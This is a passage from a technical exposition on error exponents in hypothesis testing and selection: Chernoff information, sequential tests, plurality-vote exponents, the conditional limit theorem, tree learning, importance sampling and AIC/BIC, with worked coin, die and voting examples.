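Chernoff thought it inappropriate to hold one error probability fixed while the sample grows without limit, so he minimised a weighted sum of the two error probabilities, α and β. If the weights are the prior probabilities π₀ and π₁ of the two hypotheses, this sum is the overall probability of a wrong choice, π₀α + π₁β.

This average is at most the larger of α and β, and at least the smaller prior times the larger of α and β. Constant factors do not change an exponent, so the exponent of the average is the smaller of E₀ and E₁ for any fixed priors that are both positive. Since one exponent falls when the other rises, the best choice makes them equal, which means γ = 0. Their common value is the Chernoff information:

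C = −min ln Σ p₀(x)^(1−λ) p₁(x)^λ, with the minimum over λ from 0 to 1

The sum M(λ) equals 1 at both ends of the range, so its logarithm is zero there. When p₀ and p₁ differ, the logarithm is strictly convex, so it has a single minimum, which is below zero. At this minimum, the average log-likelihood ratio under q_λ is zero. *Revisiting Chernoff Information with Likelihood Ratio Exponential Families* (2022) also derives this result for continuous distributions. For the coin, the minimum is at λ = 0.498, where q_λ has a heads probability of 0.5503 and C is 0.00508.

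The priors do affect the best rule for a given n. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes Risk for Goodness of Fit Tests*, state it as a threshold on the likelihood ratio, equal to π₀/π₁ when the two errors are equally costly and multiplied by the ratio of the costs otherwise. Odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the fair coin raise the number of heads required by 11.3, however many tosses there are. That moves the boundary from 0.550 to 0.562 for 1,000 tosses, but only by about 0.0001 for 100,000. (The argument needs a fixed alternative. Polson and colleagues show that the best average loss falls only like a power of n, up to logarithms, when the alternatives can lie arbitrarily close to p₀.)

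Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024) point out in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* that lopsided priors can matter a great deal in practice. In a version of their example, a machine is either perfect or makes 1% of its parts defective, and only one machine in a thousand is of the rarer kind. Guessing the common kind without inspecting any parts is wrong with probability 0.001. An inspector wants to cut this to 0.0001. Here C = −ln 0.99 = 0.01005, which suggests a sample of ln(10,000)/0.01005, or about 916 parts.

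If perfect machines are rare, the inspector needs 917 parts, because only a long run of good parts can outweigh the prior odds. If faulty machines are rare, 230 parts are enough. The inspector then calls a machine perfect unless a defect turns up, and only has to catch nine in ten of the faulty ones. For hypotheses that are not too far apart, Pensia and colleagues prove that the formula is right up to a constant factor when the target error is below the square of the smaller prior.

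In Chernoff's comparison of tests, a test with half the exponent of another needs about twice as many observations to reach the same error probabilities in large samples. This comparison is useful when the likelihood ratio requires too much computation. In *Large Deviation Analysis of Score-based Hypothesis Testing*, Diao, Banerjee and Tarokh (2024) calculate the exponents of a test that uses derivatives of the log-density, which neural networks can learn without the constant that makes the density integrate to one. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, such a test cannot outperform the likelihood-ratio rule when both distributions are known exactly.

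### The factor of four

The two relative entropies for the coin are 0.0204 and 0.0201, about four times the Chernoff information of 0.0051. For nearby distributions, relative entropy grows like a squared distance, D(q‖p) ≈ Σ (q(x) − p(x))² / (2p(x)). For an error under Stein's lemma, the biased coin has to produce a sample that looks fair, a deviation of 0.1. When the boundary is in the middle, either coin causes an error by deviating only 0.05. Halving the deviation reduces the relative entropy to about a quarter, from 0.1²/0.5 = 0.02 to 0.05²/0.5 = 0.005. Chernoff obtained the same ratio in the limit for two coins with nearly equal heads probabilities.

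The factor is approximate and changes when the hypotheses are far apart. For heads probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the relative entropy is 1.76 in either direction and the Chernoff information is 0.51, a ratio of 3.4.

At ordinary sample sizes, controlling both errors can take fewer than four times as many tosses. In the 5% example, 1,000 tosses gave a miss probability of about 1.3 in a million. Bringing both errors down to that level takes around 2,200 tosses, because at 1,000 tosses the exponent of the miss probability is still far from the limit given by Stein's lemma.

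An observer who can decide when to stop sampling avoids losing the factor of four. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test updates the log-likelihood ratio after every draw and stops when the total rises to a or falls to −b. Under p₁ the total grows by D(p₁‖p₀) per draw on average, so it takes about a/D(p₁‖p₀) draws to reach a. The false-alarm probability is roughly e^(−a). Setting a = nD(p₁‖p₀) therefore makes the expected number of draws about n and gives a false-alarm exponent of D(p₁‖p₀). The same reasoning with b under p₀ gives a miss exponent of D(p₀‖p₁). Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas note that the sequential test achieves both at once. For the coin, both exponents are about 0.02 per toss, although n is an average and some samples will be much longer.

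### When neither hypothesis is true

Often the data come from some third distribution p. By the law of large numbers, the average log-likelihood ratio then approaches

L(p) = D(p‖p₀) − D(p‖p₁)

With γ = 0, the rule settles on the hypothesis with the smaller relative entropy from the true distribution p. Here p is the first argument of the relative entropy because the sample will resemble p, while each hypothesis is treated as the supposed source. A selection error now means choosing the hypothesis farther from p.

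Suppose p₁ is the closer one. The rule errs when chance reverses the sign of the average log-likelihood ratio, and the cost of that is

min { D(q‖p) : L(q) ≤ 0 } = −min ln Σ p(x) ( p₀(x) / p₁(x) )^t, with the second minimum over t ≥ 0

Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas derive this formula from Sanov's theorem for any threshold. If p equals p₁, the formula gives the Chernoff information again. If p is equally far from both hypotheses, the exponent is zero, and the rule chooses each hypothesis about half the time, however large the sample.

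The boundary for the two coins stays at 0.5503 whatever the true heads probability is. If the truth is 0.56, the biased coin is the better hypothesis, but the exponent is only 0.00019, so cutting the error probability by a factor of ten takes about 12,000 further tosses, compared with about 450 if the truth is 0.6. If the truth is 0.55, the fair coin is slightly closer, and the same reduction takes about 10 million tosses. If the truth is 0.7, the exponent is 0.0496, almost ten times what it is when one of the hypotheses is correct. The exponent depends on how far the truth lies from the boundary, so the test can quickly select the closer hypothesis even when both are false.

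Small errors in the hypothesized distributions can seriously harm a test's performance. Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas found that the tests were more sensitive to these errors than to an adversary altering the sample, subject to a limit on relative entropy.

The closer hypothesis in relative entropy may also be the worse one for a particular purpose. Take the running example, where the true probabilities of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and compare these two hypotheses:

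| | A | B | C | Relative entropy from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.452 |
| p₁ | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.233 |

Only p₀ has A as the most likely answer, and it gives A exactly the right probability. Yet the likelihood-ratio rule usually chooses p₁, because p₀ makes C twenty times too rare and every C in the sample counts heavily against it. The rule chooses p₀ only if C turns up unusually rarely, in about 15% of draws instead of 20%. The probability of this decays exponentially with sample size, with exponent 0.0082, so a larger sample makes the rule more likely to choose p₁, even though p₁ has the wrong most likely answer.

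## Many options and the nearest competitor

As in the running example, the error set for any number of wrong options has one piece for each. The piece for option j contains the empirical distributions in which j ties with the best option or beats it. Let P_j(n) be the probability that a sample of n draws lands in that piece, and let I_j be the exponent of that probability. An error occurs when the sample lands in at least one piece, so with M wrong options,

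max P_j(n) ≤ P(n) ≤ Σ P_j(n) ≤ M · max P_j(n)

The factor M does not affect the exponent, because (ln M)/n tends to zero. The error exponent is therefore the smallest I_j, and the option with that I_j is the nearest competitor.

In the running example, B overtakes A with exponent 0.0257 and C does so with exponent 0.0699. The exact probabilities show how quickly B comes to dominate:

| Draws | B ties with or beats A | C ties with or beats A |
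|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.291 | 0.157 |
| 100 | 0.0134 | 0.00012 |

C is more than half as likely as B to match or overtake A in the sample after 10 draws, but less than 1% as likely after 100, so an estimate of the chance of error can then leave C out.

The nearest competitor can be hard to find when there are many options. In *A Large-Deviation Analysis of the Maximum-Likelihood Learning of Markov Tree Structures*, Tan, Anandkumar and colleagues (2009) studied a method that links variables into a tree based on how strongly each pair is dependent in the data. Ten variables allow 100 million trees, all but one of them wrong. Tan and colleagues proved that the nearest competitor differs from the true tree by a single link. In the true tree, two variables that are not neighbours depend on each other only through the path between them. The most likely mistake occurs when noise makes their dependence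 look stronger than that of a link on this path, so the method replaces that link with a direct one between the two variables. Only these swaps need checking, and their number grows as a power of the number of variables.

### Several known distributions

The same reasoning extends the Chernoff information from two known distributions to any finite number r. Each hypothesis i has a distribution p_i and a positive prior probability π_i. For each sequence of draws, the best rule picks the hypothesis with the largest product of prior and likelihood. The average error probability is the sum, over all sequences, of the products for the hypotheses that the rule did not pick.

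For a given sequence, the products not picked add up to at least the second-largest product and at most r − 1 times as much. The second-largest product is also what one gets by taking the smaller product in each pair of hypotheses and then the largest of these values. Summed over all sequences, the smaller product in a pair gives the error probability of a choice between those two hypotheses alone, up to a constant factor for the priors. Its exponent is the Chernoff information C(p_i, p_j). Since there are finitely many pairs, the overall exponent is

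min C(p_i, p_j), with the minimum over all pairs of different hypotheses

Leang and Johnson (1997), in *On the asymptotics of M-hypothesis Bayesian detection*, proved this for any costs that assign zero to correct decisions. Nussbaum and Szkoła (2011), in *An asymptotic error bound for testing multiple quantum hypotheses*, credit the version with equal priors to Salikhov. The proof is much harder for quantum states because no explicit formula for the best measurement is known when there are more than two states. Nussbaum and Szkoła built a measurement that always reaches at least a third of the smallest pairwise exponent, and Li (2015), in *Discriminating quantum states*, proved that the full exponent is attainable.

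Suppose a coin's heads probability is 0.5, 0.6 or 0.9. The Chernoff information is 0.0051 for 0.5 and 0.6, 0.068 for 0.6 and 0.9, and 0.112 for 0.5 and 0.9. The exponent of the overall error probability is the smallest of the three, 0.0051, the same as it would be if 0.9 were not an option.

The pairwise rule depends on what counts as an error. Park and Lee (2026), in *Optimal Regret Exponents for Bayesian Statistical Decision Problems*, also treat an observer who may name a list of m candidates and errs only if the truth is not among them. The relevant groups then have m + 1 hypotheses, and the exponent is the smallest value over these groups of a Chernoff information for several distributions,

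−min ln Σ p₁(x)^s₁ p₂(x)^s₂ ···, with the minimum over non-negative weights s that add up to 1

With the three coins and a list of two, this exponent is 0.112, about 22 times the exponent for a single guess. The observer can always list 0.6 together with the likelier of 0.5 and 0.9, so errors come only from confusing 0.5 with 0.9.

### The exponent of a plurality vote

In a plurality vote, let p₁ be the probability of the most likely answer and p₂ that of a rival. Among the vote distributions q in which the rival ties or leads, the one with the smallest relative entropy D(q‖p) is a tie. This is because D(q‖p) is convex in q and smallest at q = p, so it rises along the straight line from p to any distribution where the rival leads, and that line passes through a tie first. We therefore only need to minimise D(q‖p) subject to q₁ = q₂.

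Call the common value r. The other answers share the remaining 1 − 2r, and it costs least to keep them in their original proportions. This gives

D(q‖p) = 2r ln( r / √(p₁p₂) ) + (1 − 2r) ln( (1 − 2r) / (1 − p₁ − p₂) )

The right side looks like a relative entropy between two distributions on two outcomes, except that the reference weights, 2√(p₁p₂) and 1 − p₁ − p₂, do not add up to 1. Their sum is

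Z = 1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2√(p₁p₂) = 1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²

Dividing the weights by Z turns the expression into a true relative entropy minus ln Z. The relative entropy is zero when r = √(p₁p₂)/Z, so the exponent is

I = −ln( 1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)² )

For B, this gives an exponent of 0.0257 and a tie at r = 0.397, the same as tilting did earlier. For C, the square roots are 0.707 and 0.447, the square of their difference is 0.0675, and I = 0.0699.

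*Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) derives this formula from Sanov's theorem. Some other works use the simpler exponent (√p₁ − √p₂)², including *New Bounds on the Accuracy of Majority Voting for Multi-Class Classification* (2023) and *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). This exponent is slightly too small, but the difference is negligible when the two probabilities are close.

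For a fixed p₁, the exponent falls as the rival's probability rises, so the nearest competitor in a plurality vote is always the runner-up. The exponent depends on both probabilities, not only on the gap p₁ − p₂. A gap of 0.2 gives 0.0204 if the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.0551 if they are 0.3 and 0.1, because rarer answers produce less noise in the difference between the counts. A bound that uses only the gap has to allow for the noisiest case. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) applies one such bound, Hoeffding's inequality, to votes of this kind. It gives the exponent gap²/2, or 0.02 here. Keeping the probability that one rival catches up below 1% then requires about 230 draws in both cases, while the exact exponent gives about 226 in the first case and 84 in the second.

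The way wrong draws divide among the wrong answers therefore matters a great deal. Suppose A has probability 0.4:

| How the other 0.6 is divided | Error exponent |
|---|---|
| one rival with 0.6 | none: the rival wins in the long run |
| two rivals with 0.3 each | 0.0072 |
| three rivals with 0.2 each | 0.0349 |
| six rivals with 0.1 each | 0.1054 |

*Which Answers Agree?* (2026) proves a finite version of this pattern for votes among answers drawn from a recorded pool. Accuracy is lowest if all the wrong outputs in the pool give the same answer and highest if no two of them agree. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) compares concentrated and spread-out errors for three votes. With random tie-breaking, an answer A with probability 0.4 wins 35% of the time against one rival with probability 0.6, and 42% of the time against two rivals with probability 0.3 each.

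### Small gaps and ties

Each draw changes the difference between the two counts by +1 if it gives the leading answer, −1 if it gives the rival, and 0 otherwise. The mean of this change is the gap g = p₁ − p₂, and its variance is σ² = p₁ + p₂ − g². When the gap is small,

I ≈ g² / (2σ²)

This follows from the exact formula, because √p₁ − √p₂ equals g/(√p₁ + √p₂), and for nearly equal probabilities (√p₁ + √p₂)² is close to 2(p₁ + p₂). A normal approximation gives the same exponent. In the running example, g = 0.2 and σ² = 0.76, so the approximate exponent is 0.0263, compared with the exact value of 0.0257.

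Halving a small gap therefore takes about four times as many draws to keep the same error probability. The table below leaves C at 0.2 and moves A and B closer together. The last column shows the number of draws at which e^(−nI) falls to 1%:

| A | B | Gap | Exponent | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.20 | 0.02573 | 179 |
| 0.450 | 0.350 | 0.10 | 0.00629 | 732 |
| 0.425 | 0.375 | 0.05 | 0.00157 | 2,942 |

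With a gap of 0.001, more than 7 million draws are needed. At an exact tie the exponent is zero, because the true distribution lies on the edge of the error set. If A and B both have probability 0.4, each wins about half the time, however many draws there are. Whether that counts as an error depends on the purpose. Choosing either does no harm if both are equally good, but if one is correct for a reason outside the sample, it can't be identified from the vote.

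A tie between two wrong answers for second place has a much milder effect. The error set then has two nearest points instead of one, which can at most roughly double the error probability. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan note that the exponent stays the same.

### When the runner-up is not the nearest competitor

Other selection rules compare average scores, and these can vary much more for some options than for others. Suppose someone plays three games for n rounds each and picks the one with the highest average payoff:

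| Game | Payoff per round | Mean | Gap to A | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always 50 | 50 | – | – |
| B | 100 with probability 0.4, otherwise 0 | 40 | 10 | 0.0204 |
| C | 60 or 30 with equal probability | 45 | 5 | 0.0566 |

C has the second-highest mean, but B is the nearest competitor. B catches up with A if it pays out in half of the rounds instead of 40%, which has relative entropy 0.0204. C catches up if it pays 60 in two thirds of the rounds instead of half, which has relative entropy 0.0566. After 100 rounds, the probability of having caught up is 0.027 for B and 0.0004 for C.

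The approximation g²/(2σ²) gives 0.0208 for B and 0.0556 for C. B's gap g is twice C's, but its standard deviation σ is 49 points, compared with 15 for C. Tan and colleagues similarly found that a signal-to-noise ratio approximates the error exponent for trees when single observations carry little information about the true tree.

To reduce the chance of a wrong choice, it therefore helps to compare the ratios g/σ, at least when the gaps are small. In this example, studying C more closely because it ranks second would not reduce the main source of error.

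### How the number of options matters

The number of wrong options M drops out of the exponent, but it still affects how much data a reliable choice takes. Let I be the smallest exponent, and suppose that each option's probability of catching up is at most e^(−nI), as it is for votes and for average scores from finitely many outcomes. Adding up these bounds, a step known as the union bound, gives P(n) ≤ M e^(−nI). The right side falls to a target δ when

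n = ( ln M + ln(1/δ) ) / I

With I = 0.0257 and δ = 0.01, a single rival requires about 179 draws. A thousand equally close rivals require about 447, only two and a half times as many. Each further tenfold increase in M adds about 90 draws. Glynn and Juneja point out that using such a formula requires knowing I, which in practice usually has to be estimated by simulation.

The bound can require far more draws than necessary, partly because e^(−nI) overestimates the probability that a single rival catches up. The ratio of the estimate to the true probability grows like √n. In the running example, about 110 draws are enough for a 1% error probability, while the bound gives 179. When the exponents differ, multiplying by M also gives too much weight to distant options. Summing separate terms e^(−nI_j) avoids this, and C adds almost nothing to that sum.

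The bound also ignores overlap between the pieces of the error set. If A has probability 0.0363 and each of a thousand rivals has probability about 0.00096, each rival has exponent 0.0257. After 447 draws, the rivals' separate probabilities of catching up with A add to about 0.002. The actual error probability is only about 0.0003, because many rivals catch up in the same samples, those in which A hardly appears. Fewer than 300 draws are enough to reduce the error probability to 1%.

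Independent noise removes most of this overlap. Suppose we replace game B with 1,000 copies that pay out independently, and compare them all with A, which always pays 50. The chance that at least one copy catches up is then close to the sum of the separate chances, as long as that sum is small, so the ln M in the formula reflects a real increase in the risk of error. Li and Long (2026) prove a related lower limit in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*. Their task is different: guaranteeing the error rate of an AI setup chosen from M candidates with the same test examples. In the worst case, the guarantee must include a penalty of ln M, up to a term of order ln n.

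If M grows exponentially with the sample size, say M = e^(nR), then (ln M)/n equals R instead of tending to zero. The union bound becomes e^(−n(I − R)), which still shrinks exponentially if R is less than I. This condition is sharp for independent copies of game B. If R is greater than 0.0204, the expected number of copies that match or beat A in the sample grows exponentially, and the probability of picking the wrong game tends to one.

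Suppose that in a plurality vote, the correct answer A has probability 0.1 and the rest is spread evenly over e^(nR) wrong answers, with R > 0. For large n, wrong answers rarely repeat, so A almost always wins if it appears at least twice. The error probability is therefore roughly the chance that A appears at most once, which decays with exponent −ln 0.9 = 0.105 whatever the value of R. The union bound gives no useful limit on the error once R exceeds 0.105, even though the vote remains just as reliable.

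## What the data look like when an error occurs

When A loses the vote in the running example, the sample usually shows a near-tie between A and B rather than a clear win for B. This follows from the conditional limit theorem. When a rare event happens, it almost certainly happens in the most probable way it could, which the information projection describes.

### The conditional limit theorem

The idea comes from physics, where Darwin and Fowler worked out in 1922 how a fixed total energy spreads over many particles. Van Campenhout and Cover (1981), in *Maximum Entropy and Conditional Probability*, proved a version that covers dice. Suppose someone throws a fair die many times and the average is 4.5 instead of 3.5. Given that average, the distribution of the first throw converges to the fair die's distribution tilted until its mean is 4.5. A six then has probability 0.347 and a one has probability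 0.054.

They prove this by tilting the die, which multiplies the probability of each sequence by a factor that depends only on the sum of the throws. Sequences with the same sum therefore keep their relative probabilities, so the fair die and the tilted die have the same conditional distribution given an average of 4.5. The tilted die has an expected value of 4.5, so conditioning on that average hardly changes its probabilities for a single throw.

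Van Campenhout and Cover also give cases where this fails. If the possible outcomes are 0, π and 5 and the average is exactly π, every draw must have been π. Conditions such as "at least π" avoid this problem. For the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, conditioning on any value of the average has no effect in the limit.

*Conditional Limit Theorems under Markov Conditioning* (Csiszár, Cover and Choi, 1987) states the general result for finitely many outcomes. Let E be a set of distributions for which the two bounds in Sanov's theorem agree and which has a single information projection q\*. Given that the empirical distribution lies in E, it converges in probability to q\*, and the first m draws, for any fixed m, behave in the limit like m independent draws from q\*. Csiszár's *Sanov property, generalized I-projection and a conditional limit theorem* calls this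 behaviour asymptotic quasi-independence.

### Why the projection wins

Let E be a convex set with a non-empty interior. It has only one information projection, because D(q‖p) is strictly convex in q. If two distributions in E tied for the smallest value, their average would also be in E and would have a smaller value.

Now take the members of E that differ from q\* by at least some small ε in at least one coordinate. Their smallest relative entropy to p, call it D_ε, is strictly greater than D(q\*‖p). By the counting bounds, the probability that the empirical distribution is one of them, given that it lies in E, is at most

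(n+1)^k e^(−nD_ε) / P(n)

Since P(n) decays only at the rate D(q\*‖p), this ratio goes to zero exponentially fast. Tel Aviv University's *The least unlikely way maximizes entropy* (2015) proves the half-space case in a similar way and works out an example in which the outcomes −1, 0 and 1 are equally likely. When the average is at least 3/7, their frequencies approach 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

Csiszár and colleagues analyze the individual draws using the fact that all orderings of a given type are equally probable. Once the type is known, the first m draws are like m balls taken without replacement from an urn of n balls. Taking out a few balls hardly changes the proportions in a large urn, so the draws are nearly independent, with probabilities close to q\*.

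The proof of the clean bound for convex sets also gives a version for finite samples. As there, let R be the joint distribution of the n draws given the event, and r that of a single draw. For a half-space with exponent I, ln(q\*/p) averages at least I under r, so

D(R‖q\*ⁿ) = −ln P(n) − n Σ r(x) ln( q\*(x) / p(x) ) ≤ −ln P(n) − nI

When B ties with or beats A in the running example, the right side is 1.7 after 100 draws and 2.8 after 1,000. It grows only like (ln n)/2, and a block of m draws accounts for at most about m/n of it. A block therefore still behaves like independent draws from q\* if m grows more slowly than n/ln n, but the whole sample does not, because independent draws would leave B behind A almost half the time. *Long runs under a conditional limit distribution* (2012) studies such long blocks, and notes that Diaconis and Freedman treated blocks that make up a fixed fraction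 of the sample.

Draws in a short block can also be dependent if the rare event concerns pairs of successive draws. Csiszár and colleagues proved that the draws then behave like a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for each draw depend on the previous draw.

### Several projections

Suppose A has probability 0.5 and B and C have 0.25 each. The error set then has two projections, one where A and B tie at 0.369 while C has 0.261, and another with B and C exchanged. Dembo and Zeitouni prove that in such cases the empirical distribution is almost certainly close to one of the projections, and that any limiting distribution for a single draw is a weighted average of them. The weights here are equal by symmetry, so a single draw from an erroneous sample is B with probability 0.315, although nearly every large erroneous sample contains about 36.9% or 26.1% B's. The draws are not independent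 even in the limit, because many early B's make it more likely that B is the answer that catches up with A.

Dembo and Zeitouni's theorem does not determine the weights of the projections. These need not be equal, although Grendar (2004) claims in *Conditional Equi-concentration of Types* that the probability always divides equally among the projections, apart from isolated points. In one counterexample, the outcomes A, B and C are equally likely, and a sample counts as an error if A makes up at least half of it, or if B makes up at least half and C is at least as frequent as A. The projections are (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), which have the same relative entropy to the truth. The condition on C excludes about half of the samples in which B makes up at least half, so A accounts for two thirds of the errors and B for one third. The shape of the error set around a projection changes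 its weight without changing the exponent.

### Errors in the running example

In the running example, the only projection is the tie at (0.397, 0.397, 0.205). After 100 or more draws, C causes so few errors that it is enough to look at samples in which B ties with or beats A. Their average composition is:

| Draws | A | B | C | B's average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.384 | 0.410 | 0.206 | 2.6 votes |
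| 1,000 | 0.396 | 0.399 | 0.205 | 3.3 votes |
| limit | 0.397 | 0.397 | 0.205 | 3.4 votes |

These are also the exact probabilities for any single draw in such a sample. The shortage of A's is spread over the whole sample, so there is no bad stretch to find and remove.

When an error occurs, B's lead stays at a few votes as the sample size n grows, even though the lead's typical random fluctuation grows like √n. In large samples, an error with one more vote of lead is about √0.6, or 0.775, times as likely. About 23% of errors are exact ties, and B leads by ten votes or more in about 8%, however large the sample is.

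As the number of draws grows, large leads for B soon become a negligible share of errors. After 100 draws, B leads by at least ten percentage points in about 3% of errors. The probability of such a lead decays with exponent 0.0576, compared with 0.0257 for a tie, so after 1,000 draws only about one error in 100 trillion has a lead that large.

Most near-ties still give the correct answer, however. If A leads B by d votes in a sample, swapping every A and B multiplies the sample's probability by (0.3/0.5)^d, so A is (5/3)^d times as likely as B to lead by d votes. When the lead is one vote, A is ahead five times out of eight, and when it is ten votes, the odds are 165 to 1 in A's favor. These odds do not depend on the number of draws. An observer who does not know the true probabilities cannot calculate them, but the example shows why the lead in votes matters more than the percentage.

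Errors in tests between two known distributions also happen near the boundary. Dembo and Zeitouni leave the proof for false alarms as an exercise. If the test compares a fair coin with a 0.6 coin and has equal error exponents, samples that cause either a false alarm or a miss contain about 55% heads.

### Learning a tree of dependences

When an error occurs in Tan and colleagues' study of tree learning, one true link and one false link are typically nearly tied. With d variables, d^(d−2) − 1 of the possible trees are wrong. The learning method, which Chow and Liu published in 1968, calculates the mutual information of each pair of variables from the sample and picks the tree whose links have the largest total. Mutual information is the relative entropy between the pair's joint distribution and the distribution it would have if the two variables were independent. Adding links in decreasing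 order of mutual information, and skipping any that would close a loop, produces the same tree, so only the order of the values matters.

Let e be a true link and e′ an unlinked pair with less mutual information. A crossover occurs when e′ has at least as much mutual information as e in the sample. By Sanov's theorem, its probability decays at the crossover rate

J(e, e′) = min { D(q‖p) : e and e′ have equal mutual information under q }

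Here p is the true joint distribution of the three or four variables in the two pairs. The constraint is not convex, so a numerical search can get stuck in a local minimum. Tan and colleagues therefore ran their search from several starting points.

The nearest competitor, which Tan and colleagues call the dominant error tree, has only one wrong link because two would require two crossovers in the same sample, which is no more probable than either crossover alone. The error exponent is therefore the smallest J(e, e′) over all unlinked pairs e′ and all links e on the path between the two variables in e′. With d variables, there are at most (d−1)²(d−2)/2 crossovers to check, or 324 when d = 10.

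If every combination of values has positive probability, the exponent is positive exactly when the true tree connects all the variables. When one variable is independent of all the others, the true distribution does not determine where to attach it, and the exponent is zero. Tan and colleagues also consider true distributions that are not trees. The method should then find the closest tree in relative entropy, and if several are equally close, any of them counts as correct.

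Their approximation for pairs that are hard to tell apart is

J(e, e′) ≈ ( I(e) − I(e′) )² / ( 2 Var(s_e − s_e′) )

where I(e) is the mutual information of e, and s_e is the log-ratio of the pair's joint probability to the product of its separate probabilities. The mean of s_e is I(e), so this is again a squared gap divided by twice a variance.

One test of the formula used four binary variables, with one in the centre linked to the other three. The central variable is 0 with probability 1/3. Each outer variable is 0 with probability 1/2 + γ if the centre is 0, and 1/2 − γ if the centre is 1. By symmetry, all the crossovers that matter have the same rate. The approximation started close to the true rate and moved away as γ rose from 0 to 0.2. It was too low at γ = 0.01 and too high at γ = 0.2.

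The two rates match well for small γ partly because both go to zero. For a weak link with correlation a, the mutual information is about a²/2, and the formula gives a rate of a²/8. In the most likely crossover, the observed correlation of the true link falls to a/2 and that of the false link rises from almost zero to a/2, which gives a true rate of a²/4. At γ = 0.01, the true rate is about 0.00009, while the formula gives about 0.00004. A planner who relied on the formula would collect twice as much data as necessary.

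Tan and colleagues also computed the exponent from the empirical distribution, as anyone with only a sample must. This estimate converges to the true exponent, but at γ = 0.01 it needed about 8 million observations to get close. With that many observations, the chance of picking a wrong tree is negligible, so estimating the exponent takes far more data than finding the tree.

The shape of the tree also affects how hard it is to learn. In a companion paper on Gaussian variables, Tan and colleagues found that, for fixed correlations along the links, the star is the hardest tree to learn and the chain is the easiest. They left open whether some other method has a better exponent than Chow and Liu's.

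### Simulating very rare errors

To check the exponents, Tan and colleagues simulated the whole procedure 10 million times for γ = 0.01 and 500 million times for γ = 0.2, where errors are rarer. Plain simulation needs about 100/P runs to estimate a probability P with a standard error of 10% of P. In the running example, the probability that B ties with or beats A after 1,000 draws is 4.1 × 10⁻¹³, so estimating it this precisely would take about 240 trillion runs.

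Importance sampling draws from a distribution that makes the error common, then weights the results to correct for the change. Each run consists of n draws from the tilted distribution q\* instead of p. A run with an error counts as the probability of its sequence under p divided by its probability under q\*, and any other run counts as zero. The expected value of the average is the error probability under p, because multiplying a sequence's probability under q\* by this ratio gives its probability under p. Van Campenhout and Cover use the same identity in their proof.

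For B overtaking A, the weight is

e^(−nI) × 0.775^d

where d is B's lead. About half the runs now contain an error, and no weight exceeds e^(−nI). About 830 runs are enough for a standard error of 10% after 1,000 draws, and the number required grows only like √n.

The method can fail badly if the error can occur in several likely ways and the simulation samples for only one of them. Suppose the probabilities are again 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, with 1,000 draws per run, and the simulation samples from the projection in which A and B tie. C's count then reaches A's in only about one run in 130,000. A simulation of 10,000 runs will probably contain no such run, so its estimate will be about half the true error probability, with an apparent standard error of about 3% and nothing in the output to reveal the problem.

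The estimate is still correct on average, but only because extremely rare runs have enormous weights. The mean squared weight decays like 0.974ⁿ, while the corresponding figure in plain simulation, where each error counts as 1, decays like 0.957ⁿ. Tilting toward only one route therefore gives a larger true variance than not tilting.

The simulation can solve this problem with a mixture, picking one of the two projections at random for each run and making all of that run's draws from it. Each sequence's weight is its probability under p divided by the average of its probabilities under the two projections. Every error then has a weight of at most 2e^(−nI), whichever answer caught up. In the original running example, sampling only from B's projection does little harm because C causes so few of the errors.

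The four-variable star has six equally likely routes to an error, since each of the three unlinked pairs can replace either of the two links on its path. A simulation aimed at only one route would typically give an estimate of a sixth of the true error probability or less. The list of crossovers shows which routes a mixture has to include. But even including every route no longer guarantees the bound on the weights, because the set of distributions that produce a crossover is not convex.

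## Choosing between model families with unknown parameters

Each hypothesis in the tests above was a single distribution. Statisticians more often compare families of distributions whose members differ in an unknown parameter, such as coins with any heads probability. When one family contains another, the larger one always fits the data at least as well, so choosing by fit alone can select it even when the smaller one is correct. Tan and colleagues could choose the tree with the best fit because all their trees have the same number of links.

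### Why selection needs a penalty

The fit of a family is the highest log-likelihood that any of its members gives the sample. Under a distribution p, a sequence with empirical distribution q has log-probability −n[H(q) + D(q‖p)], so the best-fitting member is the one with the smallest D(q‖p). If a family F₁ contains a smaller family F₀, moving from F₀ to F₁ improves the fit by

G = n [ min { D(q‖p) : p in F₀ } − min { D(q‖p) : p in F₁ } ]

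The gain G is never negative, because the second minimum is taken over all of F₀ and more. If F₀ contains only the fair coin and F₁ contains all coins, G is zero only when exactly half the tosses are heads. That can't happen in 101 tosses, so someone who tosses a fair coin 101 times and picks the family that fits better will always call the coin biased.

If the true distribution is in F₀, the gain G comes from fitting noise. For well-behaved families, 2G approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per extra parameter, so G averages about ½ per extra parameter, however large n is. If the true distribution is in F₁ and its relative entropy from F₀ is positive, G grows in proportion to n. A penalty on the larger family that goes to infinity more slowly than n will therefore distinguish the two cases once n is large enough.

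### AIC, BIC and description length

The Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is designed for good prediction, subtracts the number of free parameters, d, from the fit and picks the family with the highest result. On average, estimating a parameter improves the fit to the sample by about ½ and worsens the fit to a fresh sample of the same size by about ½, so the observed fit is too high by about 1 per parameter.

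The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) subtracts (d/2) ln n from a family's maximum log-likelihood, where d is the number of parameters and n is the sample size. Gideon Schwarz derived it in 1978 as an approximation to a Bayesian score, which averages the likelihood over a prior distribution of the parameters instead of maximising it. In a large sample, only parameter values within about 1/√n of the best one have a likelihood near the maximum. Each parameter therefore reduces the average by a factor of order √n, which lowers its logarithm by about ½ ln n.

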